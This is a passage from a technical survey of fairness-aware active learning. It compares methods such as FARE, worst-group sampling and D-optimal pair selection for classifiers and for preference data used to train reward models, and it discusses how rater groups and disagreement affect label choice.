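FAL and Falcon trade fairness against accuracy without guaranteeing a particular level of either. In *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2023) instead look for the most accurate classifier whose gap stays under a fixed limit, such as 0.1. They object that earlier methods often exceed such a limit, and that the published experiments on Adult relied on 2,000, 3,000 or even 15,000 existing labels. They attribute the 2,000 to FAL, but Anahideh and colleagues report starting with 6 labels. The 2,000 may refer to the labelled set that FAL needs for measures other than demographic parity.

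Camilleri and colleagues' method, FARE, draws half of each batch to improve accuracy. To choose these items, it trains ten classifiers, each on a copy of the current data in which every label has a 10% chance of being flipped, and favours items on which they disagree. It draws the other half so that each group contributes the same number of items on average. This balance is needed because the gap in error rates between two groups can be estimated only as precisely as the error rate of the group with less data.

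Both halves distort the sample, which FARE corrects with importance weights. An item's weight is its probability under plain random sampling divided by its probability under the sampling actually used. For example, if 100 items in a pool of 1,000 come from a smaller group, group-balanced sampling alone gives each of them a probability of $0.5/100 = 0.005$, compared with 0.001 under random sampling, so its weight is 0.2. Items from the larger group have a weight of 1.8. In a sample of 50 items from each group, the smaller group has a total weight of 10 and the larger a total of 90, just as in the pool. Oversampling therefore gives more precise estimates for the smaller group without increasing its influence on average accuracy. Anyone who oversamples a group to increase its influence would have to leave these weights out.

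FARE's safety margin allows for the remaining estimation error. With $n$ labels and a limit of 0.1, it requires the gap in its own data to be below $0.1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.05 with 400 labels and zero with 100. The margin is a rule of thumb. Camilleri and colleagues also prove a formal bound for equalised odds, but keeping its main error term below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take roughly 750,000 labels, even if both groups and both label values were equally common.

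They tested FARE on six datasets and measured the gap in equal opportunity. The most informative comparison is with random sampling followed by the same fairness-constrained training. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Dataset | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: FARE | Accuracy: FAL | Gap: random | Gap: FARE | Gap: FAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 82.5% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.144 |
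| Bank | 81.3% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| German credit | 66.6% | 66.8% | 67.2% | 0.104 | 0.097 | 0.124 |
| Adult | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 0.068 | 0.065 | 0.102 |
| COMPAS | 64.6% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.304 |
| Crime | 95.0% | 95.9% | 95.5% | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.066 |

FAL missed the target on four of the six datasets, though only narrowly on Adult. Random sampling met it or came very close on all six, so most of FARE's fairness comes from how it trains rather than what it labels. FARE's sampling did save labels on the drug, Adult and crime data, where random sampling needed 1.4 to 2 times as many to reach the same accuracy. There was no clear difference on the bank and COMPAS data.

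FARE can also miss the target in individual runs when its average gap is below 0.1. On the drug data, its average gap was 0.098 with a standard error of 0.006 over 100 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.06. Many runs must have measured gaps above 0.1, although part of this spread is noise from a small test set.

Group-balanced sampling helped most when one group was rare. On an artificial dataset with a large imbalance, FARE's gap was 0.095, compared with 0.123 when Camilleri and colleagues removed the balanced half. But FARE was right only 59% of the time on that dataset, compared with 90% for FAL, which had a gap of 0.40.

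### Sampling from the group that is worst off

*Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler method for raising worst-group performance. The method measures the model's loss for each group, draws the next example from the group with the highest loss, updates the model and repeats. The paper proves that for models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, this approaches the lowest achievable worst-group loss. The error has one term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps and another that depends on how many examples are available for measuring the smallest group's loss.

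Abernethy and colleagues prefer this goal to parity, which a model can reach just by getting worse for the better-served group. Their method accepts worse results for better-served groups only to help the worst-served one. On two small datasets, the worst-served group's loss fell during training while the losses of other groups typically rose.

Choosing the group that currently looks worst can go wrong if the estimates are poor. A group with few labels may look well served by luck, in which case the algorithm stops sampling it and never discovers the mistake. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, found that purely greedy sampling often got stuck on the wrong mixture of groups. Their version adds a bonus for uncertainty and draws from the group $z$ with the highest

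$$\hat{L}_z + \frac{c_0}{\sqrt{N_z}},$$

where $\hat{L}_z$ is the group's estimated loss, $N_z$ is its number of labels and $c_0$ sets the size of the bonus. Groups with few labels get the benefit of the doubt. In the version with theoretical guarantees, any group whose count falls too far behind also moves to the front of the queue.

The method helps when the worst-served group is also scarce. In UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, classifiers that predicted gender were least accurate for Asian people, who made up 14% of the images. Both adaptive methods tested there clearly beat random and equal sampling on worst-group accuracy. In the Adult data, though, the worst-served group was white men, who made up 63% of the records. Every sampling scheme ended with a worst-group accuracy of about 80.5%, which is roughly the best that logistic regression can do for white men even when trained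 on them alone. Worst-group sampling would therefore keep collecting labels for the largest group with almost no benefit.

A group can have a high error rate because its cases are hard to predict, and more data will not change that. Abernethy and colleagues address this by drawing some examples from the whole population, with a probability that the developer sets. Shekhar and colleagues add a term to their score that rises when a group's accuracy has been improving and falls when it has stalled. In a simulation where one group soon reached its ceiling, adding this term raised accuracy for the other group by 4 points and left the worst-off group's accuracy about the same.

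### Spending where labels help most

Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, build the whole method around how much each group would gain. A group's learning curve $M_k(n_1, \dots, n_K)$ gives the expected performance for group $k$ when the training data contain $n_1$ items from group 1, $n_2$ from group 2 and so on. The developer gives each group an importance $a_k$ and solves

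$$\max_{n}\ \sum_k a_k M_k(n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k c_k n_k \le B,$$

where $c_k$ is the cost of one label from group $k$ and $B$ is the budget.

Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that detects deforestation in satellite images from four countries. The budget is 1,000, and a label costs 1 in every country except country 3, where it costs 2. Performance in country 1 is

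$$M_1 = \sqrt{n_1 + 0.3\,n_2 + 0.3\,n_3 + 0.3\,n_4},$$

so a foreign image is worth 30% of a local one, and each extra image adds less than the one before. Countries 3 and 4 follow the same pattern. Country 2 is harder, because even its own images count for only 0.5.

Equal sampling uses the whole budget to take 200 images from each country. Country 1 scores $\sqrt{200 + 0.3 \times 600} \approx 19.5$, while country 2 scores $\sqrt{100 + 180} \approx 16.7$. Equalizing the four scores requires spending almost half of the budget on country 2. The table also shows sampling in proportion to land area, where country 4 is half the size of the others, and the division of the budget that gives the highest average score.

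| Aim | Images bought, countries 1 to 4 | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| In proportion to area | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 19.7 | 16.7 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Equal performance | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

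Buying nothing in countries 2 and 3 gives the highest average score. At that point, spending one more unit of money in country 1 would raise the sum of the four scores by 0.043, compared with 0.035 in country 2 and 0.025 in country 3.

Cai and colleagues present this as a success for optimisation over rules of thumb, and the average is 14% higher than under parity. But countries 2 and 3 score 17.3 instead of 18.8, which is the highest score any division of the budget can guarantee the worst-off country in this example. So worst-group sampling is the right choice only if the goal is to help the worst-off country rather than to raise the average. Choosing between those goals is a value judgement, which the weights $a_k$ make explicit. Raising country 4's weight to 1.5, for instance, shifts the best division to 143 images from country 1 and 857 from country 4. Cai and colleagues also mention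 a logarithmic version, in which an improvement counts for more when a group is doing badly.

Equal weights therefore direct money away from groups that are expensive to reach or hard to learn about, and those may well be the groups that are under-represented in existing data.

Developers don't usually know the learning curves in advance, so Cai and colleagues propose buying labels in small batches. Before each batch, they use recent results to estimate how much performance would rise per unit spent on each group, then spend on the group where it would rise most. They prove that this finds the best division of the budget when each group's labels have diminishing returns and their benefit doesn't depend on how many labels the other groups have. The four-country example doesn't meet the second condition, but the method still found the best division.

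They also compared it with worst-group sampling in a simulation of genetic risk scores, with a separate model for people of European and African ancestry. They measured performance as the average health benefit from using the scores to decide whom to treat. Increasing the number of samples from 500 to 5,000 raised this benefit from 0.16 to 0.45 for the European group and from 1.69 to 2.31 for the African group. (These values come from the simulation's settings, and real risk scores tend to be less accurate for people of African ancestry.) Worst-group sampling took every sample from the European group, whose performance stayed lower however much data it received, so the African group missed out on a larger gain.

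### What these methods take for granted

Almost all of these methods require knowing an item's group before collecting its label. Without this information, FARE cannot balance groups and worst-group sampling cannot draw items from the worst group. *FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement by allowing the group to become known only when the label arrives, as in a survey that records people's demographics along with their answers. It favours items that should be informative about the outcome and penalises items that would teach the model a link between outcome and group.

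Whether FairBED appears fairer than ordinary uncertainty sampling can depend on the measure used. In one test, Hedman and colleagues used census data to predict income, with 400 labels and sex as the group. They measured how much a prediction changed when only the person's recorded sex changed. The average change was 0.059 for random sampling, 0.042 for FairBED with a mild penalty, and 0.033 for FairBED with a penalty ten times as large. Accuracy was 82.9%, 80.1% and 74.1%, respectively. Uncertainty sampling had a larger average change, 0.086, but it was the most accurate method, at 84.1%, and had a smaller gap in demographic parity than FairBED with the mild penalty (0.181 compared with 0.230).

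The methods also assume that each item has one true label. Abernethy and colleagues warn that if the labels reflect biased decisions, such as arrests by prejudiced police, a model that predicts them well for every group will reproduce the bias. Real disagreement between groups causes a different problem. Suppose two groups always choose opposite answers, and a single model predicts the first group's choice with probability $p$. The groups' losses are $-\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$, and the larger loss is smallest at $p = 0.5$, where both equal 0.69. Worst-group sampling would switch between the groups until the model was guessing for both. This conflict can't arise in Cai and colleagues' four-country example, where data from one country always help the others. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the majority's comparisons made the model worse for users with rare preferences.

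Finally, unfairness has to be measured during sampling, which requires labels for any criterion other than demographic parity. Shekhar and colleagues draw two examples at every step, one for training and one for measuring, so half of their labels go to measurement. On the commute task, Falcon started with 2,446 labelled items for training and 2,446 for validation, more in total than the 4,000 labels it then acquired. The number of labels needed for measurement grows with the number of groups. If a model is right about 65% of the time, measuring its accuracy for one group to within 5 percentage points takes about 350 independent labels from that group, so eight groups take about 2,800.

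## What has to change when the thing labelled is a comparison between two answers?

Fairness-aware sampling for classifiers chooses single items to label, and one of the two possible labels is favourable. In preference data, each item is a comparison between two answers, and neither label is more favourable than the other. These differences change how much the model can learn from a label and what it means to treat groups equally.

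### How developers choose pairs now

Open preference datasets mostly pair answers by a fixed rule, as Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) describe in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, developers drew four answers to each prompt at random and had a language model score them. They then paired the highest-scoring answer with one of the other three. Datasets built this way helped to train the open models Tulu 3 and Olmo 2. For Olmo 3, developers paired answers from a large and a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's answer was better. These rules don't take into account what the reward model has already learned or which groups the raters and prompt writers belong to.

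### The information in one comparison

Statisticians measure how much an observation can teach a model by its Fisher information. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$. In a neural network, $\phi$ can be the output of the last layer before the score. Let $d = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$ be the difference between the two answers' features, so that the Bradley–Terry model gives $p = \sigma(\theta^\top d)$. If $h$ is 1 when the rater prefers answer 1 and 0 otherwise, the log-likelihood of the choice is

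$$\ell = h\log p + (1-h)\log(1-p).$$

The derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so differentiating $\ell$ with respect to $\theta$ gives $(h-p)\,d$. Differentiating again gives $-p(1-p)\,dd^\top$, and the Fisher information is the negative of this:

$$I = p(1-p)\,dd^\top.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the choice is hardest to predict. The matrix $dd^\top$ records which features differ between the answers, and by how much. Summing the information over all comparisons gives $M$, whose inverse approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights.

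Entropy depends only on $p$. Two nearly identical answers have $p$ close to 0.5, so uncertainty sampling ranks them near the top. But $d$ is close to zero, so the rater's choice gives the model almost no information.

D-optimal design takes both factors into account. It chooses comparisons that maximise the determinant of $M$, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. Adding one comparison changes the determinant to

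$$\det(M)\,\big(1 + p(1-p)\,d^\top M^{-1}d\big).$$

Suppose answers have two features, level of detail and religiousness. Past comparisons have given the model 10 units of information about detail and 1 about religiousness, so the determinant starts at 10.

| Pair | Difference in detail | Difference in religiousness | $p$ | Entropy | Determinant after labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 10.25 |
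| B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 11.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 10.00 |

Uncertainty sampling would choose A or C. D-optimal design would choose B, because the model has so little data on how people respond to religious answers. D-optimal design can therefore help a group whose preferences depend on features that past comparisons rarely varied, even though it doesn't use group membership.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compared eight selection methods, including D-optimal design, entropy, the largest predicted difference in reward, and a method that seeks varied features without using predictions. The experiments used two datasets of prompts from Anthropic and answers from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the methods chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of 20,000. Reward models trained on pairs chosen by D-optimal design ranked test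 answers most accurately and varied least between runs, whether or not the design counted information from earlier rounds. Small batches with frequent retraining worked best. Retraining took minutes, because the reward model was a small network on top of fixed features.

All the labels in this experiment came from an existing reward model, so there were no groups of people to disagree. The formula for $I$ is exact only for a reward that is linear in its features. For deep networks it is an approximation, and Liu, Shi and Sun note that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are.

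### Near-ties or clear differences?

D-optimal design can waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear. Suppose the model estimates that one pair's reward difference lies between 0.5 and 2.5, and another's between −0.2 and 0.4. The first range is wider, but the model already knows which answer wins. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore choose the pair with the highest

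$$D(d) - |\hat\theta^\top d|,$$

where $D(d)$ is half the width of the range and $\hat\theta^\top d$ is the estimated reward difference. The two pairs score −0.5 and 0.2, so the second goes to raters.

Zhao and Jun also prove a guarantee for a more elaborate version of the method. The number of labels it needs to order every pair correctly depends mainly on

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_d \frac{d^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} d}{(\theta^{*\top} d)^2},$$

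where $\lambda$ is the share of labels that each pair receives, $H(\lambda)$ is the resulting information per label and $\theta^*$ contains the true weights. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, whereas this one adapts to how hard the pairs actually are. In an example with 100 independent pairs, 99 have a true reward difference of 1 and the other has a difference of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a method that only narrows the widest range needs $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ labels. The greedy rule above needs $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$.

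The guarantee assumes that every pair has a true winner. If two equally large groups firmly prefer opposite answers, the pooled reward difference is zero and $\rho^*$ is infinite, so the method would keep collecting labels for that pair, as uncertainty sampling does.

On human choices from Anthropic's data, Zhao and Jun's greedy rule produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random, uncertainty and D-optimal sampling. D-optimal sampling did well early but improved slowly, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. The greedy rule also did best when the reward models were used to pick the best of eight answers, though some of those differences could be due to chance.

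Melikidze and colleagues reached a different conclusion about which pairs to label. They had 30 language models answer each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset, and used an ensemble to estimate each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. They then used different rules to select pairs of answers for a language model to judge. The table shows how much the data from each rule improved an 8-billion-parameter language model's average score on four benchmarks and a reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test.

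| Rule | Pair selected | Language model, points gained | Reward model, points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four and one of the others | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | Large model's and small model's | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | Pair with the most uncertain outcome | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two that may be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
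| DRTS | One that may be best, one that may be worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences as noise if they are below 0.8 points for the language model or 2 points for the reward model. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was no better than random for reward models. Their own methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, look for large gaps and did well on both tests. MaxMin also did well, but it requires judging all 30 answers.

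The label savings were much larger for the language model than for the reward models. Training the language model on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons collected with DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than training it on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

Comparisons between clearly different answers give more information than near-ties. Although $p(1-p)$ falls as the outcome becomes more predictable, $dd^\top$ grows with the square of the difference. If two answers differ by $z$ in a single feature with a weight of 1, the information is $z^2p(1-p)$, which peaks at $z \approx 2.4$, where $p$ is about 0.92.

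Uncertainty sampling tends to skip pairs where the model is confident but wrong about which answer a group prefers. A rule that favours large gaps could send those pairs to raters, and labels from the group would correct the model. Melikidze and colleagues' experiment could not test this because a single language model supplied every label.

### Is active selection worth the trouble?

Active selection does not always beat random sampling. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO, where the language model being trained writes the candidate answers. The active method chose the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest gap in reward. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, three models trained on random pairs beat their starting versions 86%, 85% and 69% of the time, compared with 79%, 66% and 65% for active selection. Each cycle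 of selection and training also took 20 times as long with active selection. Active selection did help prevent one small model from losing its general abilities when weaker judges supplied the labels. The study covered one selection method and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The strongest evidence in favour is Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which matched the results of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. But the system also changed the training signal and updated both models continually as labels arrived, so the reduction in labels can't be attributed to selection alone.

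Most of these experiments use language models or reward models as judges, which can favour active selection by removing human disagreement. But according to *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026), a judge's errors may cancel out over a random sample but not over an actively chosen one. For example, a judge might overrate formal answers to some prompts and underrate them for others. If the sampler mostly picks prompts where the judge overrates formal answers, the reward model will learn to favour formality.

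### Parity when the order is arbitrary

If we apply demographic parity to comparisons by counting "answer 1 preferred" as the favourable prediction, the result depends on the order in which the answers are listed, so it does not measure fairness. Suppose the reward model predicts "answer 1 preferred" for 70% of group A's comparisons and 40% of group B's. If we randomly shuffle the order of the two answers in every comparison, group A's rate becomes $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5$, and group B's becomes $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$. The gap disappears, although neither the reward model nor people's choices have changed. Listing the model's favoured answer first for group A and second for group B would create a gap of 100 percentage points.

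Demographic parity remains unsuitable even if the order of the two answers has a meaning. If the more religious answer always came first, for example, parity would require the reward model to predict that believers and atheists choose it equally often, so the model would have to ignore a real difference in what the two groups want.

Equalised odds does better, because it also uses the person's actual choice. Let $a_g$ be the model's accuracy for group $g$. With the answers in random order, the model predicts answer 1 for a share $a_g$ of the people in the group who chose it, and for a share $1-a_g$ of those who chose answer 2. Both shares are equal across groups exactly when accuracy is, so equalised odds reduces to equal accuracy. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026), which imposes fairness during training, reaches the same result by defining a prediction as positive if the reward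 model scores the human's preferred answer higher.

Several measures are still valid when the order of the two answers is swapped. Let $p_w$ be the probability that the model gives to the answer a person chose. The table gives estimates of how many labelled test comparisons each measure needs, at 95% confidence and assuming independent labels.

| Measure | What it compares across groups | Test labels needed |
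|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often $p_w > 0.5$ | About 700 per group, to measure a gap between two groups to within 5 points |
| Brier loss | The average of $(1-p_w)^2$ | About 320 per group, to measure each group's loss to within 0.02 |
| Calibration | Whether the favoured answer wins 80% of the time when the model predicts 80%, and so on | About 480 per group, for five bands of confidence, each to within 10 points |
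| Worst-group accuracy | The lowest accuracy of any group | About 350 per group, to measure each group's accuracy to within 5 points |

These figures assume 65% accuracy. For Brier loss, they assume a model that always gives its favoured answer a 70% probability and is right 70% of the time. That model has a Brier loss of 0.21, and one that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.25. An error of 0.02 is therefore half the difference between a useful model and a coin toss, and halving the error would take four times as many labels.

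Each measure has weaknesses. Equal accuracy can be unattainable if one group's members disagree more among themselves. A model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated for every group when the order of the two answers is random, but useless. Worst-group accuracy tends to look too low when there are many groups. If a model's true accuracy is 65% for all eight groups, and we test it on 350 labels from each, the lowest result will average about 61%.

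The most useful combination is probably worst-group accuracy as the goal and Brier loss as a check, since Brier loss also reveals misplaced confidence. As with classifiers, the test set should be a random sample of each group's comparisons.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) offers some evidence that active sampling can help the worst-served group. It measures distortion, which compares the best achievable result with the actual one and is ideally 1. Active sampling reduced the worst group's distortion from 1.091 to 1.080 in a study of coffee ratings and from 1.099 to 1.070 in one of text completions. These gains are small, and the two versions compared also scaled their scores differently, so active sampling may not explain all of the difference.

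### An acquisition score for comparisons

The Fair Active Learning score, which adds a label's expected effect on unfairness to its entropy, can be adapted to comparisons. The following version is an illustration and not a published method:

$$A_i = \alpha\log\!\big(1 + p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i^\top M^{-1}d_i\big) + (1-\alpha)\big(F - q_iF_{i,1} - (1-q_i)F_{i,0}\big).$$

The logarithm is the information gain from D-optimal design. $F$ is the highest average loss of any group on test comparisons. $F_{i,1}$ and $F_{i,0}$ are its values after retraining with answer 1 or answer 2, respectively, as the winner, and $q_i$ is the probability that the rater will choose answer 1. As before, both parts need rescaling across the pool. Swapping the answers leaves the score unchanged, because $d_i$ changes sign, $p_i$ becomes $1-p_i$, and the two outcomes are exchanged along with their probabilities.

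Fair Active Learning would set $q_i$ equal to the model's own prediction $p_i$. With a linear reward, a new label moves the weights by roughly $M^{-1}d_i(h-p_i)$. If $p_i$ is 0.8, the factor $h-p_i$ is 0.2 when the rater chooses answer 1 and −0.8 when they choose answer 2. Under the model's own probabilities, the average is $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$. The logistic loss is convex, so weight changes that average zero cannot reduce its expected value. Under this approximation, the fairness part of the score would not be positive for any pair.

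Suppose the rater comes from a group in which only 30% would choose answer 1. The average becomes $0.3 \times 0.2 - 0.7 \times 0.8 = -0.5$, which moves the model towards the group's view. The score can then be used to find comparisons that should help the group. But estimating $q_i$ requires labels from that group, and a scarce group has few. The sampler also needs the rater's group as an input before it selects a pair, and some designs choose the rater along with the pair.

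To estimate how long retraining for every possible label would take, suppose a reward model has 8 billion parameters and trains on 10,000 comparisons between answers of 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each. That makes 10 million tokens, ignoring the prompts. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one training run takes $4.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or about 20 minutes on a GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second. Scoring a pool of 20,000 pairs takes 40,000 runs, two per pair, or about a year and a half on that GPU. Even a shortlist of 64 pairs would take 43 hours.

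Freezing the network and updating only the final weights makes the score practical to compute. With 4,096 features and 2,800 test comparisons, the approximate update above takes under a trillion operations for the whole pool, which a GPU can finish in seconds. But the model then can't learn distinctions missing from its features. For example, if the features don't capture whether an answer sounds natural in a dialect, no choice of comparisons will teach the model to reward that.

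### Has the model not learned, or do people disagree?

A prediction near 50% can reflect too little data (epistemic uncertainty) or a real split in people's choices (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble of $K$ reward models gives a way to separate them. If model $k$ predicts $p_k$ and the average prediction is $\bar p$, then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k) + \text{epistemic uncertainty}.$$

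Suppose half the models predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9. The entropy of the average is 1, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47, so the remaining 0.53 is epistemic and a label should help. If every model predicts 0.5, both entropies are 1, so the epistemic part is 0 and more labels would probably confirm that opinion is split.

*AERO* (2026) avoids split pairs by excluding a pair from training if the models' average entropy exceeds a limit. This saves labels when people are indifferent or choosing carelessly. But a pair that divides two groups also has high entropy, so the filter could remove the comparisons that reveal a preference conflict.

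Agreement within the ensemble also doesn't show that the model has learned a group's preferences. If nearly all the labels come from the majority, every model may predict 0.95 for an answer that most of a small group would reject. The ensemble's spread reflects uncertainty about the pooled population, and the small group barely affects that spread.

To distinguish conflict between groups from indifference, we need labels from several people for the same pair, and we need to know each person's group. We can then do the same subtraction with groups in place of models. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large group choose answer 1, the pooled entropy is 1 and the average entropy within groups is 0.47. The difference, 0.53, measures how much of the disagreement is between the groups. If both groups split evenly, the difference is zero.

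Some reward models are designed to represent disagreement directly. The usual assumption is that the reward is fixed, but *RewardUQ* describes an alternative in which it can vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains models of this kind to predict both the average reward and its spread, using four datasets with several labels per comparison. A large spread still does not show which raters disagree with each other.

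Disagreement may also weaken active learning in general. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) studies simulated control tasks, mostly with consistent artificial labels. When the researchers switched to choices from many human raters, none of the active methods beat its random counterpart. But none of the methods predicted those choices well, so the cause could be something other than disagreement.

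### Contrasts missing from the pool

An acquisition score can only rank the pairs it has. Let $u$ be a direction in feature space, such as how religious an answer is. The information that a set of comparisons provides about $u$ is

$$u^\top M u = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(u^\top d_i)^2.$$

If the two answers in every available pair are equally religious, each $u^\top d_i$ is zero, so the sum is zero no matter which pairs the sampler picks or who rates them.

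Using more language models to write the answers doesn't solve this problem. Melikidze and colleagues' pool of 30 models produced answers that differed widely in quality, but the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues surveyed still gave answers with similar values. Zhang and colleagues found that these answers covered 41% of human preference scores. That figure probably overstates the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case where a person chose the default answer from Meta's Llama model. People chose that answer from 35% of the time in India to 61% in the United States. When the analysis included those choices, people's preferences leaned more towards self-expression but remained balanced between traditional and secular values.

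Zhang and colleagues' solution is to ask one model to write four diverse answers together. This is a form of negatively correlated sampling, in which an answer is less likely to appear if the set already contains a similar one.

They tested whether this helps training by using PRISM prompts with three sets of candidate answers: answers sampled from a single Llama model in the usual way, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers from a single Llama model with negatively correlated sampling. GPT-4o picked the answers that best expressed a given value. They then trained a small Llama model on these choices, using supervised training and DPO. The table shows how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than it had before training, where 50% means no change.

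| Value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Negatively correlated answers gave win rates between 55% and 96% across all the fine-tuning methods and both sizes of Llama model the researchers tested. Results were weaker when they only showed the model examples in its prompt. In that setting, the smaller model scored 43% for survival values, which was worse than with PRISM's original answers.

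The experiment is strong evidence that the choice of candidate answers limits what a model can learn. It is weaker evidence about human groups, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results. It shows that a model can learn a value when the labels consistently favour it, but real raters are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure whether a reward model predicted any group's choices more accurately.

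Researchers used the method to collect human choices for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Of these comparisons, 66% are not in English. For each opening prompt, people chose among three negatively correlated answers and a default one. The median person supplied 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can check whether an uncertain prediction reflects real disagreement.

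Country may be a poor guide to that disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within each of the five countries they surveyed, and in a similar pattern across all five. They suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday matters, such as travel and writing, and not politics.

Even with negatively correlated sampling, many of the sets still had no answer expressing traditional or survival values. A developer could explicitly request the contrast that matters to a group, but would have to ask the group first if they didn't already know what it was.

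## What changes when the groups are groups of raters?

Asking a group which contrasts matter to it requires choosing whom to ask as well as what to ask. Fairness-aware methods for classifiers rarely face this choice. In a loan dataset, for example, the group is a trait of the applicant, such as sex, and the repayment record is the same whoever looks it up. Preference labels come from raters who themselves belong to the groups, and two raters may label the same pair of answers differently without either being wrong. A developer therefore buys each label for a combination of a prompt $x$, two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a rater $u$.

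Extra loan records from a small group add new inputs, which usually differ from the larger group's in features such as income and job history, so a classifier can learn a different rule for them. But extra labels from a small rater group can be for the same prompt and answers that the larger group judged. A pooled reward model does not take $u$ as an input, so it must give those answers the same scores for both groups.

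There is a partial exception when raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 530 of the original participants, points out that a model trained on pooled data can still learn which answers suit the people who ask certain kinds of question. This doesn't help when two groups ask the same question and want different answers.

### One pair of answers, two groups

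Suppose group A makes up 80% of raters and group B the other 20%. On one pair, A's members choose answer 1 with probability 0.8 and B's with probability 0.3. If labels arrive in proportion to the groups' sizes, the share for answer 1 is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.70.$$

With enough labels, the reward model will fit a gap of $\ln(0.70/0.30) \approx 0.85$ in favour of answer 1. Labels from A alone would give a gap of 1.39, and labels from B alone a gap of −0.85. If B supplies a share $b$ of the labels, the fitted probability for answer 1 is $0.8 - 0.5b$.

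| B's share of labels | Fitted probability | Reward gap | Answer ranked first | Correct for A | Correct for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.00 | Tie | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 0.40 | −0.41 | 2 | 20% | 70% |

Equal sampling makes B's share of the labels two and a half times as large, but the model still ranks answer 1 higher. It only becomes less confident, which lowers B's average loss from 0.95 to 0.74 and raises A's from 0.53 to 0.64. The ranking flips once B supplies more than 60% of the labels. The model then mispredicts most of A's choices, and its accuracy across the whole population falls from 70% to 30%. Worst-group sampling would settle where B supplies 60% of the labels and the model scores both answers equally.

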